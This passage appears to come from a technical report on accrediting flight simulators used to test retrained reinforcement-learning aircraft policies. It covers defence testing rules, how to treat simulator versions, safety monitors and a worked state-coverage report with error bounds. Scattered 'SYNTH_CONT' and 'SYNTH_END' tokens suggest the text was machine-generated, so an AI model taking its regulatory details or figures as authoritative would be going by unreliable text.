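An accreditation authority could still ask for the measure under the existing rules. Instruction 5000.61 requires accreditation for a specific intended use, and programmes must document that use, the simulator version, the data sources and the acceptance criteria. They don't have to record the policy version, but if they included it in the description of the intended use, a retrained policy would be a new use. According to the modeling guidebook, simulators need new accreditation for each new use in operational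 testing, though the work can usually focus on what has changed.

Retraining triggers some duties under Manual 5000.101. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train each model, and what testing and validation must follow. Programme managers must also set criteria for new tests after the system enters service. These rules cover retesting the AI model and the system that contains it, but they don't require anyone to compare the states the new policy visits with the simulator's old validation data, and they don't apply to reinforcement learning.

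The rules are less clear on whether retraining also counts as changing the simulator. The autonomy guidebook recommends running the system's actual software inside the simulation where practical. If a programme treats that software as part of the simulator, a new policy creates a new simulator version, and the instruction requires validation throughout a simulator's life. If the programme instead treats the policy as something tested in the simulator, the simulator version stays the same. Programmes can avoid the ambiguity by stating in the accreditation plan that each new policy version requires a new coverage calculation.

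The guidebook also recommends updating simulations as the system and its surroundings change, and warns that testing a system that learns during use gives only a snapshot of its performance. It proposes checking after missions that operating conditions are still within the models' limits. If the weather, terrain and threats stay the same, a retrained policy might pass those checks while visiting very different states.

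The guidebook also accepts weaker evidence for certification if the aircraft carries a validated monitor that can block unsafe actions. But the monitor's interventions lead to new states, such as the sudden nose-down movements discussed earlier, so coverage should be calculated using visits from runs with the monitor switched on.

### What a coverage report should contain

A coverage report should let the accreditation authority see where the data are missing and how much that could matter. For the running example, it would include:

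| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and use | Simulator, policy and monitor versions; missions; dates |
| Live data | 200 points, none used to build or adjust the simulator |
| Cells | Three speeds by two angles of attack, with boundaries chosen before the results |
| Omissions | Actions and wind |
| Source of the visits | Number of simulated runs and estimated share of visits to unseen cells |
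| Envelope coverage | 5 of 6 cells |
| Visits in cells with live data | 85% with at least 1 point, 60% with at least 10, 40% with at least 20 |
| Visits without live data | 15%, all in cell F |
| Reason for the gap | Whether the test plan excluded cell F or the flights failed to reach it |
| Nearest live points to the gap | Cell E, half the range of speeds away |
| Plain average error | 0.032 |
| Weighted error, counting cell F as zero | 0.080, with a standard error of 0.026 |
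| Weights | Average 0.85, largest 12.5, effective sample size 37 |
| Range for the policy's average error | 0.080 to 0.230, or about 0.03 to 0.28 with sampling error |
| Events that require a new report | A new policy, simulator, monitor or set of missions |

The report should include the plain average only for comparison. If it gives a narrower range than the table does, it should state the extra assumption behind that range and the measurement that could refute it. It should also give the limit on whole missions, which in this example is too loose to guarantee any particular success rate.

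Suppose the accreditation plan requires an average error of at most 0.15. The upper limit of 0.230 fails this requirement, even though the weighted error of 0.080 is below 0.15. If 0.080 were exact, 22 independent live points in cell F with an average error of 0.20 would be enough to meet the requirement at 95% confidence. But 0.080 is uncertain, mainly because cell E has only four points, so the engineers would need more flights in cell E too.

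After retraining, the engineers would repeat the calculation with the new visits. Suppose the new policy makes 30% of its visits to cell F, 25% to E, 15% each to C and D, 10% to B and 5% to A. Envelope coverage would still be five cells out of six. The weighted error would fall from 0.080 to 0.073, but the highest possible average error would rise from 0.230 to 0.373.
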